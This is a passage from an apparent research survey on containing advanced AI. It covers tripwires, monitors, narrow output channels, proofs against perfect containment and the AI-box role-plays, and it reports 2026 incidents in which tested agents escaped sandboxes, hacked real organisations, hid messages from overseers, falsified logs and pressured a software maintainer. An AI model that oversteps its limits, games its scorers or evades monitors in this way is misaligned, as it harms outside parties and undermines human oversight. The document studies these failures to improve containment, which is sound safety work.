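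The same difficulty appeared long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. In a later study of code from twelve AI models, a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

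Babcock and colleagues advise designers to combine techniques from different categories, such as physical isolation, operating-system sandboxes and virtual machines, because products in the same category tend to have similar strengths and limitations.

### Gaps between the layers

Very different protections can leave gaps where they meet. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby, 2018) uses "stovepiping" to describe containment mechanisms that aren't integrated with one another, and argues that it concentrates risk, prevents information sharing and leaves pockets without any control. For example, one team might restrict the network while another monitors files, each assuming that the other is watching the point where files enter the network.

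Their argument is theoretical and relies heavily on analogies with antivirus software and attacks on existing AI systems. They did not build a container or measure how often such gaps occur. The concern is still reasonable, especially for a container built from existing tools that different people made for different purposes.

But integration goes too far if one control program manages every layer, because that program becomes the kind of shared component that ruined the calculation above. It would be better for the layers to share alarms, so that staff can respond to one failure before the next, and for each layer to keep working if the others fail.

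### Two kinds of tripwire

Without tripwires, a system could attack the container's layers one at a time and keep its progress. Tripwires alert developers to a failed attempt, so they can halt the system after the first sign of trouble. Babcock and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A semantic tripwire responds to the content of the system's thoughts or plans, such as a plan to deceive its developers. A technical tripwire responds to how the system is running, such as signs that it has modified itself or that code is executing where it shouldn't.

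In 2017 semantic tripwires seemed out of reach because nobody knew what algorithms an AGI would use. A version of them is now possible because language models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which a person or another model can read. But these tripwires are becoming less dependable as models get better at reasoning without writing down the steps.

Technical tripwires do not require readable reasoning, but they can detect only what somebody thought to measure. One such tripwire revealed AISI's incident in July 2026, when general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, but the behaviour had already been going on for up to three days. AISI concluded that monitoring designed for the evaluation could have caught it sooner.

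A tripwire's effectiveness also depends on how people respond to it. Developers who see too many false alarms may ignore or disable it, much as Claude Code's users approved nearly every request. Babcock and colleagues add that a tripwire may have to censor the details of what it detected. A system that can influence those details could use an alert to send a message to the person who reads it.

### How much can a few answers reveal?

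A container can also protect people from manipulation by limiting how much the system can tell them. Yampolskiy proposed allowing only a small number of yes/no answers, which the container shuffles before release. With so little output, the system has almost no room for an argument, a threat or a hidden message.

A system restricted to ten yes/no answers can send only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different messages, because each answer doubles the number of possibilities. If it could instead write a 300-word page, with just two options for each word, it could produce 2³⁰⁰ different pages, or about 10⁹⁰, and a real writer has far more than two options per word.

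Ten answers can still be valuable, because they would be enough to pick one chemical compound out of a thousand for researchers to test first. But the system could not explain its choice, describe an unexpected danger or suggest that the researchers had asked the wrong question.

The limit has to apply to all sessions together. Ten answers a day add up to 3,650 yes/no choices in a year, many more than the imaginary page contains. A narrow channel also does not make the answers true. If researchers ask whether a drug is safe and act on a false "yes" without checking it, a single answer can cause harm.

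The slides for *The AGI Containment Problem* suggest that two kinds of output are safer to read than text the system composed freely: information it controls only indirectly, and output it optimised for a known purpose other than persuasion. They also suggest that publishing any output is much riskier than showing it to developers, who can be trained to treat it with caution.

### Light, medium and heavy containment

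Most researchers could not work with ten answers per test. Babcock and colleagues' *The AGI Containment Problem* therefore grades containment by how much it hinders them, and gives examples of each grade. The last column of the table covers information that could help a system escape.

| Grade | Cost to researchers | Examples | Keeping sensitive information from the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Small, comparable to using a software library | Virtual machines, network firewalls, software sandboxes | A filter on the data that researchers supply |
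| Medium | Noticeable, but within the same order of magnitude | Independent supervision in real time, tested by drills; specialised hardware; preventing the system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs | An artificial environment with few clues about the outside world |
| Heavy | Severe loss of performance or usefulness | A few shuffled yes/no answers; computation on encrypted data; a very inaccessible data centre | A virtual world with a theoretical guarantee that it reveals nothing significant about the outside |

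Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without being able to read it. The intermediate steps are meaningless to anyone without the key, which the developers keep elsewhere. This method belongs in the heavy grade because it slows the work so much. For heavy containment, Babcock and colleagues also ask for strong theoretical reasons to believe that even a superintelligent system could not get around the containment.

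The grades can change as tools improve. For example, a reliable measure that runs fast but does not work with researchers' preferred software counts as medium until somebody makes it compatible. A medium container uses some of the layers of a heavy one, and a light container uses some of those in a medium one.

By these definitions, much of today's containment is light. The virtual machines, sandboxes and network limits around Anthropic's products are all light, while the real-time monitoring that AISI added in 2026 is closer to medium. *The AGI Containment Problem* describes light containment as sufficient for the research of 2016 but unlikely to be enough for systems that have shown they can improve themselves.

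The table's last column is the most outdated. Security experts usually distrust designs that are safe only while they remain secret, but Babcock and colleagues argued that secrecy could work here because researchers control everything the system learns. That was plausible for a program that played computer games, but present-day language models have already read about psychology, negotiation and computer security in their training text. Developers can still hide the details of a particular container, but they have largely given up keeping other useful knowledge from the system.

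### What Anthropic learned from its products

One general principle in Anthropic's May 2026 account of containing the agents its customers use is to limit what an agent can reach before trying to influence what it tends to do. A password that never enters the sandbox can't leak from it, whether through a careless user, a misbehaving model or an attacker. In an internal exercise in February 2026, Claude carried out a harmful request in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came through a legitimate user, so the model's own safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's access to files and the network would have stopped the harmful request.

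Another principle is to expect custom-built parts to be the weakest. The standard isolation software in Anthropic's products had already survived years of attacks by skilled people, and it proved dependable. In the company's most consequential incident, a network filter it had built itself failed. This agrees with the soundness criterion, since widely used software gets far more independent review. It is also a problem for anyone containing advanced AI, because adapting ordinary tools to large clusters and graphics processors requires new parts. A good record against human attackers is only limited evidence of how the same software would perform against a much more capable system.

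Isolation also makes a system harder to observe, as Cowork's corporate customers found with their security software. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve records of what happened inside the virtual machine, but acknowledges that these don't replace live monitoring. It advises other developers to plan for the problem early. Researchers need to see inside even more, because they are running the system to observe it. They have to build ways to do this into the container, and each one is another channel they must control.

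## Can a container hold an AI smarter than its keepers?

Bostrom calls an AI superintelligent if it is "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Many writers on containment doubt that people could contain such a system for long. Some argue from mathematics, some from people's need to look inside the container, and some from games in which one person persuades another to open it. These arguments support different conclusions, and none shows how long a container would last.

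### What the halting problem rules out

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that basic limits of computing make it impossible to contain a superintelligence. In the 2021 journal version, they narrowed the claim to "total containment".

Their proof builds on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a program will finish or run forever. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. A checker may give the right answer for many programs, but there will always be some for which it fails.

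Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable if a control program can stop it whenever running it would harm people, and let it run otherwise. The control program therefore needs a perfect harm checker. The proof that nobody can write one goes like this:

1. Suppose somebody has written a perfect harm checker. Given any program and any input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
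2. Pick any program T and input I, and ask whether T eventually stops.
3. Write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful if T ever finishes.
4. The new program harms people if T stops, and only then.
5. Give the new program to the harm checker. The answer "harmful" means that T stops, and "harmless" means that it runs forever.
6. The harm checker can now solve the halting problem for every program, which Turing proved impossible. So a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

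To extend its argument from programs in general to AI, the paper assumes that a superintelligent machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as input. The checker would then have to handle every possible case.

The proof is sound, but it is about checkers, and much of a container doesn't work by checking. Developers who unplug a network cable don't have to predict what the system would have sent. The proof matters more for what they let through. For example, if a system writes programs for people to run, no filter can pass all the harmless ones and stop all the harmful ones.

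Developers could still err on the safe side by blocking everything they cannot show to be harmless. This would waste a lot of good work but would not contradict the theorem. At the extreme, they could refuse to run the system.

Turing's result also depends on unlimited memory and time. A real computer has a finite number of states, and if it receives no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever. In principle, a checker could watch until the program either stopped or repeated itself, but even a tiny memory has far too many possible states for this to be practical. A time limit is more useful, since developers can always find out whether a program stops within an hour by running it in isolation for an hour.

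*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, raises another objection. It argues that engineers don't need a method that works for arbitrary programs, because they only have to understand the particular program in front of them, which they can write to be easy to check. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

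Alfonseca and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They grant that formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, works for narrow classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think it useless for a machine built to tackle epidemics or climate change. CSER replies that engineers could design even a very capable AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs. That may be possible, but developers have built coding agents that routinely write and run new programs. CSER also accepts that an AI's behaviour may be very hard to predict in practice.

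The busy beaver puzzle shows that people can sometimes solve particular cases of a problem that has no general solution. The puzzle is to find, among all simple programs of a given size, the one that runs longest before stopping. No general method can solve it for every size. When the 2021 paper appeared, mathematicians had not settled the case of machines with five internal states, where the best known candidate runs for 47,176,870 steps. An online collaboration settled it in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. But that case took decades, and any modern AI is enormously more complicated than a five-state machine.

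Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate checks might bring the error rate as low as anyone likes, though never to zero. People already accept this with ordinary software. They open apps on their phones even though nobody has proved that doing so won't start a war. This is less reassuring for a superintelligent system, which, unlike an ordinary app, might search for the cases that its checkers get wrong.

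### Watching the box opens it a little

Chalmers, who had proposed starting AI systems off in simulated worlds, reached a similar conclusion without mathematics. Developers would have to observe such a world to learn anything from it, and observing it would let information pass into our world and affect what they did next.

The observers also have the power to let the system out. If it could talk to them, it could describe the diseases it would cure if released. Even without a conversation, a system that knew people were watching, and had read enough human writing to predict their reactions, could behave in whatever way would get it released. Chalmers concluded that developers would also have to stop information from leaking in. They would have to avoid talking to the system, keep human texts from it and remove quirks in the simulated world that hinted at a designer. Present-day language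 models don't meet this condition because they are trained on human text.

The argument moves rather quickly from information getting out to the system getting out. Observers can learn from a light whether a test has finished, but a system that can communicate only through that light is unlikely to persuade them to do anything. The danger depends on how much the system can communicate, how well it understands its audience and what that audience can do for it.

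Chalmers thought a superintelligence that wanted to escape would almost certainly succeed. With earlier, less capable systems, he thought it reasonable to hope for at least an initial period in which people could observe them without handing over control. If the systems seemed safe, developers could relax the limits in stages, first allowing some communication, and later giving them physical equipment and access to their own code.

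In reply, Yampolskiy proposed narrowing the channel, for instance to the few yes/no answers described earlier. According to Alfonseca and colleagues, he also held that nobody should ever let an AI out of its box. This rule spares staff from having to judge whether the system's case for release is honest, but they still have to keep the rule, and they will still act on the system's answers. The rule also changes the purpose of containment, which for Chalmers was to study a system in order to decide whether to release it. Under Yampolskiy's rule, any benefit would always have to come through the narrow channel.

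### The AI-box role-plays

People kept telling Yudkowsky that they could always refuse to let an AI out of its box, whatever it wrote on the screen, so in 2002 he offered to test this.

In each game, Yudkowsky played the AI and another person played the gatekeeper in a private text chat that lasted at least two hours. Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game, in March, and $20 in the second, in July, if the gatekeeper had not let him out by the end. Both gatekeepers let him out.

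Yudkowsky afterwards wrote down rules for future games, which he said he had followed as the AI. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and the gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so a trick doesn't count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and may drop out of character. Neither player may reveal what was said without the other's consent. Yudkowsky wanted this secrecy so that onlookers couldn't read the winning argument and decide that it would never have worked on them.

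People then offered him much larger stakes, some in the thousands of dollars. He played three more games, won the first, lost the other two and stopped.

Other people have repeated the game with mixed results. A forum user called Tuxedage lost once as the AI. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports that Tuxedage then won once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI. Two more gatekeepers each paid $300 to play, a price that would have risen to $750 if they had lost. *AI Box Experiment Update #3* reports that Tuxedage lost to both, after putting the chances of winning at 90% and 85%. The gatekeepers had put Tuxedage's chances at 2% and under 1%, but both said they had come close to giving in.

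*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a later game between two people who lived together, with no money at stake. The gatekeeper, datawitch, had been certain of winning but gave in after about four hours. The AI players lost in the games described in *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* and *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection*.

| Who played the AI | Games | Times the gatekeeper let the AI out |
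|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | 2 |
| Yudkowsky, later games | 3 | 1 |
| Tuxedage | 4 | 1 |
| Tuxedage's opponent | 1 | 0 |
| datawitch's opponent | 1 | 1 |
| The players in the other two reports | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 5 |

These 13 games are nothing like a random sample. Yudkowsky chose to play people who recommended boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. People are also more likely to write about a surprising result. Under datawitch's post, three commenters said they had won as the gatekeeper, and one of them suggested that such wins go unreported because everybody expects them. The list also leaves out at least one AI victory that Tuxedage mentions. Even if the sample were random, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 14% to 68%.

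The secrecy makes the results harder to interpret. Independent readers of the logs from two of Tuxedage's games confirmed that the players had kept to the rules, but outsiders cannot tell why any of the gatekeepers gave in. Some may have wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI, or may not have minded losing, since a gatekeeper in a role-play knows that nothing terrible will happen if the AI gets out.

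Other differences might make the game harder for the AI than reality. The AI player is only human and has a few hours, whereas a real system might talk to its keepers every working day. But a real gatekeeper could think overnight and ask colleagues, which the rules forbid. Yudkowsky suggested a version in which the AI would have to convince all or most of a committee of gatekeepers. That would tell us more about a well-run laboratory.

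Yudkowsky describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". If the players reported honestly, the games refute the claim that no human could persuade a determined gatekeeper. They also show that confidence beforehand is a poor guide to the outcome, since datawitch was as sure of winning as the gatekeepers who held out. But a developer cannot learn from them how often trained staff would give in, or how much more persuasive an AI would be than a person.

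Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter that skill at persuasion, once a theoretical risk of AI, is now appearing in deployed systems. It is therefore unwise to assume that only a superintelligence could influence its keepers. But changing someone's opinion is much easier than getting them to break a safety rule that they understand and that colleagues enforce.

### Is a system that only answers questions safer?

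If the danger comes from what a system can do in the world, developers could build an Oracle AI, which only answers questions. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed an oracle architecture in *Thinking inside the box* and discussed how to measure an oracle's accuracy, which questions might be safe to ask, and how it might manipulate the people asking them.

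A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, concludes that oracles are "not particularly safe" but are still strictly safer than general AIs. A general AI can also answer questions, so it can do any harm that an oracle could do through its answers, as well as other kinds of harm. Confining a system to answers also makes further precautions easier to apply, since there is only one kind of output to control.

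The advantage could disappear if people behaved differently around an oracle. The companion paper warns that they might come to depend on it. A government that followed an oracle's advice on every important decision would give it great influence, even if the oracle never acted directly on anything outside its box.

Bostrom later suggested building several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only when all of them agreed. This should catch errors that only one oracle makes. It would do less against errors they share, and systems built by similar methods often go wrong on the same cases, as Yang found with AI checkers.

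Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also considered utility indifference, which means designing a system's goals so that it gains nothing by influencing a particular event. If a system has nothing to gain from leaving its container, a weak point in the container is much less dangerous.

### An agent with no reason to leave

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) works this approach out mathematically. It starts from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose the actions that bring it the most reward. A person might reward the agent for good work, but a sufficiently capable agent could get more reward by seizing control of it and stopping anyone from interfering. Power over the outside world would help it do that.

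Their agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a disconnected computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI works in episodes and tries to maximise only the reward for the current one. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets zero reward for the remaining steps.

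BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then every reward it is designed to maximize is already fixed. Taking over the world would therefore not increase its reward, even if it knew everything, including exactly how to do it.

However, BoMAI acts on what it believes about its rewards, and because it has to learn how the world works, those beliefs might be slightly wrong. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that comes to think of its reward as the number stored in the computer's memory rather than the one the operator typed. Both beliefs would fit everything BoMAI had seen, as long as nobody had ever tampered with the memory. But the mistaken one might give it a reason to influence events outside, so that somebody there would later change the stored number.

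BoMAI plans with whichever model of the world it currently finds most probable, so Cohen and colleagues tilted the odds against the dangerous models. They expected that a model in which outside events affect the current episode's reward would need more memory, because it has to keep track of the outside world as well as the room while the episode is under way. They therefore made a model's starting probability proportional to:

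β^ℓ

Here ℓ is the number of memory cells the model may use during an episode, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. If β is 1/2, ten extra cells cut a model's starting probability by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If β is 1/100, a single extra cell cuts it by a factor of 100.

Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events that BoMAI's own actions in that episode cause. Their safety theorem can be written as:

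lim (β → 0) P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a benign model) = 1

Designers can bring the probability that BoMAI eventually loses all interest in outside power as close to 1 as they like by making the memory penalty severe enough. Another theorem shows that BoMAI will eventually earn at least as much reward as the human mentor who chooses its actions in some episodes while it learns. Together, these results describe an AI that is at least as capable as a person and has no reason to escape.

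The assumptions are hard to meet:

- The real world has to be among the models that BoMAI considers. To guarantee this, BoMAI would have to consider a gigantic range of possible worlds and simulate each of them. Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable", so nobody can build it as described.
- Every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign has to need more memory than a perfectly accurate one. As evidence, the paper observes that among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. That is consistent with the assumption but a long way from establishing it.
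- The room has to block information completely, and nobody may tamper with the computer. Cohen and colleagues designed a room to stop every known way that information can travel, which leaves any unknown ways.
- The agent has to care only about the current episode. BoMAI does by definition, but developers have no way to guarantee this in a system whose goals emerge from training.

The theorem also guarantees safety only eventually, without specifying after how many episodes. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, which the mentor could demonstrate early on. It would probably learn this long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, but developers most need the container to work in that early period, when they know least about the system.

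Even a BoMAI with no interest in the outside world might give bad answers. It earns reward for convincing the operator, and a convincing answer can be wrong if the operator can't spot the error. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because developers could notice the mistakes and adjust the system, or ask it in a later episode to argue against its earlier proposal. That seems too relaxed for cases where somebody acts on a wrong answer before anyone notices it's wrong.

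The design is much better suited to a system that gives advice than to today's agents. A coding agent can act on the outside world as it works, so in BoMAI's terms its door would be open for the whole episode.

### Perfect containment and buying time

People who say that nobody can contain a superintelligence may mean that no container is perfect, that every container fails against a capable enough system, or that containers are useless. The evidence differs greatly between these claims.

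Perfect containment is impossible in at least two senses. Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no check can be flawless on every program, and Chalmers argued that a system can't be useful without affecting anybody. Yampolskiy (2022) concludes that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled", which leaves room for partial control. Few container designers have promised more than partial protection. Babcock and colleagues offered only a "certain level of safety" against leaks, manipulation and attacks from inside.

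Any practical container would also plausibly fail above some level of ability. The arguments from Vinge's prisoner and Chalmers's observers support this, and the role-plays add a little evidence. But nobody has shown where that level is, and it probably varies with the container. A system that could talk its way out in a month of open conversation might fail if it could give only ten yes/no answers. BoMAI illustrates that greater ability need not lead to escape if the system has nothing to gain by it, although nobody knows how to build such a system. Developers also can't rely on a general test to detect when a system has passed the level. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that the mathematics that rules out a perfect harm checker also rules out a perfect test for superintelligence.

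Neither of these claims implies that containers are useless, since developers may only need one to buy time. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a container has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. The chance that it fails at some point during a 30-day test is:

1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3%

Over a year, the chance rises to about 31%. The same container might be acceptable for a short test of a moderately dangerous system but reckless for holding it permanently. The calculation assumes the daily chance stays constant. If the system can remember and learn from its failed attempts, the daily chance will rise, and a secure reset between tests becomes more valuable.

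## How have containers held up in practice?

Nearly all the public evidence of containers failing around advanced AI dates from 2026, and most of it comes from cybersecurity tests. In these tests, evaluators ask a model to break into a simulated system. They usually turn off the filters that block hacking in released products to find out the most the model can do. The container then has to do work that several protections would share in a product, against a model whose task is to get past barriers. Containers around other kinds of research may well hold up better.

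### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The most serious failure came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in to ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. But agents sometimes need to install software, so all the sandboxes could reach one internal service that fetched packages from outside.

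In May, while OpenAI was training new research models, agents began leaving notes for one another in that service, and they later exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. OpenAI missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It rebuilt the service in early July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, and restarted its tests. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to exchange messages and get online.

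Some of the agents looked for solutions to the test, inferred that Hugging Face might have them, and broke in over the following days. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private code repositories. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they had also used accounts on four other services. Inside OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to a cluster of research computers. OpenAI says that none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

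Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Three days later, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's network started the investigation that connected that activity to the intrusion.

Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They had concluded from public material about the test that the scorer would also check how they got the answer, so they carried on for days. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, and the break-in did not raise their scores. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. This is fairly close to the Super Mario example, in which a system leaves the game only because it can get a higher score outside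 it.

The difficulty of the test also contributed. OpenAI found 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents allowed more reasoning also joined in more often. But some agents left after recognising that the others were attacking real systems, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

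OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. It ran monitors that read models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents often wrote explicitly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after the incident, about a system it had expanded in response, and someone would still have had to act on the alert to stop the breach.

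OpenAI reports that on 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. Separate network controls blocked the attempt, but the agent then got around them through the package service.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

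An outside testing company, Irregular, had built the environments. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The models had not escaped from anything, because the barrier that both companies assumed was there did not exist. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point.

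Anthropic later found a fourth incident, and the four had quite different outcomes:

- Claude Opus 4.7, in four separate runs, attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public code library, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it, and one of them gave the model a way into a security company's infrastructure.
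- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

Nobody noticed the first three cases at the time, including the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached. Anthropic's first search also missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which it came across in August while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, looked more closely at 9.2 million, and found no further case as serious, according to its alignment assessment of September 2026.

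Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Other layers would probably have helped. Anthropic found that its newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch this behaviour, and that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

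Another of its monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. OpenAI's estimate about its own monitors is therefore not a reason to rely on them alone, since they work best when the model's written reasoning is candid.

Anthropic's own sandboxes did better. Anthropic reviewed recent tests it had run inside its sandbox software and found no run in which a model had broken through the boundary to reach outside resources. Models had exploited various misconfigurations, but had not compromised anything beyond the sandbox.

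### When the internet access was deliberate

In AISI's case, the agents used internet access that evaluators had given them. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs with seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

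AISI had judged open internet access acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement soon enough as models improved. In some runs, faulty task wording also led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. The wording explains only part of the behaviour, since agents also overstepped when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

Anthropic's next report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), describes four kinds of smaller failures. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind an access restriction or a fee, and got around limits in its own tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

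Anthropic judged that the behaviour had minimal real-world impact and was much less severe than in the earlier incidents. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off web access in all its internal tests, and that one of the submissions was an invented tip to the police. These cases slightly broaden the record because some arose while staff were using Claude for their own work.

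### Which requirements failed?

The six container requirements set out earlier help to separate these cases. The last column of the table lists the requirements each case violated.

| Case | What was meant to limit the agents | How the failure came to light | Requirements that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to July | No internet access and no contact between agents | Hugging Face's own detection, then an alert at OpenAI | No unintended channels; separate experiments; secure reset; reliable checks |
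| Anthropic's four incidents | No internet access | Anthropic's searches of old transcripts | No unintended channels; reliable checks |
| AISI, July | The scope of the task, with internet access on | General security monitoring | Separate experiments; reliable checks |
| Anthropic, October | Restrictions on particular tools, sites and data | Anthropic's observation of its own models | No unintended channels, in part |

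OpenAI's reset failed in a way that the requirement does not describe. Rebuilding the package service in July cleared the message board, but it did not remove what the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained that model while the board and the internet connection existed, and agents running it soon created a new board. The reset also failed in the more familiar way. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the service and used it to regain administrator access.

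AISI's runs were not fully separate either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI had chosen to leave the internet connection open, so it doesn't count as a failed channel.

Accurate logs held up best. METR found falsified passages in some of the transcripts it examined at OpenAI. OpenAI confirms that agents sometimes tried to alter their records to fool the automatic scorer, but none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its scorers and monitors read. Anthropic's researchers used complete transcripts to restart models from chosen points in an incident and change the evidence the models saw. These reruns were less strictly reproducible than the requirement specifies, but they led the company to revise its explanation.

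### Why the counts give no failure rate

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but this may understate the failure rate, which should count only runs in which the container could have failed in this way. Anthropic included runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but it doesn't say how many actually had an open connection. If, hypothetically, only 1,000 did, the rate would be 6 in 1,000.

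The wider search covered roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious as the four Anthropic already knew about. Those four involved seven runs, or about 1 in 69 million transcripts. The apparent rate had fallen nearly 3,000-fold from the earlier figure, although neither the models nor the containers had changed.

The number of failures is uncertain too. Anthropic's first search missed an incident, and other developers may have had incidents that they never looked for. One could reasonably count OpenAI's case as one failure or as about 1,200, since that many agents communicated when they should have been kept apart.

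AISI ran one evaluation 122 times and reviewed every run, so its results show how often agents took unsanctioned actions. They did so in 8% of runs overall, including 21% for Mythos 5 (9 of 43 runs) and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (1 of 35). The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs between them, which at 95% confidence is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. All these figures are calculated as if the runs were independent, which was not entirely true, and they apply to one difficult challenge with internet access.

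It helps to split the rate into two parts:

P(failure in a run) = P(the agent tries to cross the boundary) × P(the boundary gives way when it tries)

A low incident count could mean that the container is strong or that the model rarely tested it. To tell which, developers would have to measure separately how strong the container is and how often the model tests it.

### What deliberate tests measure

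Anthropic weakened a sandbox on purpose to test how often its models would take advantage of it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

This is a large improvement in the first part of the formula, but it doesn't measure the second, because Anthropic had made sure there was an opening to use. A rate of 3.1% is also less reassuring when developers run many tests. In 100 such scenarios, they should expect about three violations, and the chance of seeing none is only about 4%.

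How often models overstep their limits depends heavily on how much the task tempts them to. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise, modelled on its own incidents, whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did this only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to real systems.

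Instructions matter at least as much. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can drop more than 100-fold when they run with the instructions and surrounding software of a released product. Differences between companies' rates would therefore reflect how the tests were set up as well as the models.

Much less public evidence exists about how often a sound boundary gives way under attack. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped often enough to remove all doubt. The tester concludes that an ordinary virtual machine has too many features open to attack to contain an agent skilled at hacking any longer. The quoted passage gives no escape rate, but it makes Anthropic's good experience with standard isolation software in its products less reassuring to developers, because agents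 there were mostly trying to do office work or write programs.

### Why did the containers fail?

Anthropic first attributed its incidents to misconfiguration, describing them in July as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The company had told its models that they had no internet access, so they "arguably reasonably" took the real systems they found to be part of the exercise. It was cautiously optimistic that better monitoring and controls, along with continued alignment work, could overcome the problem.

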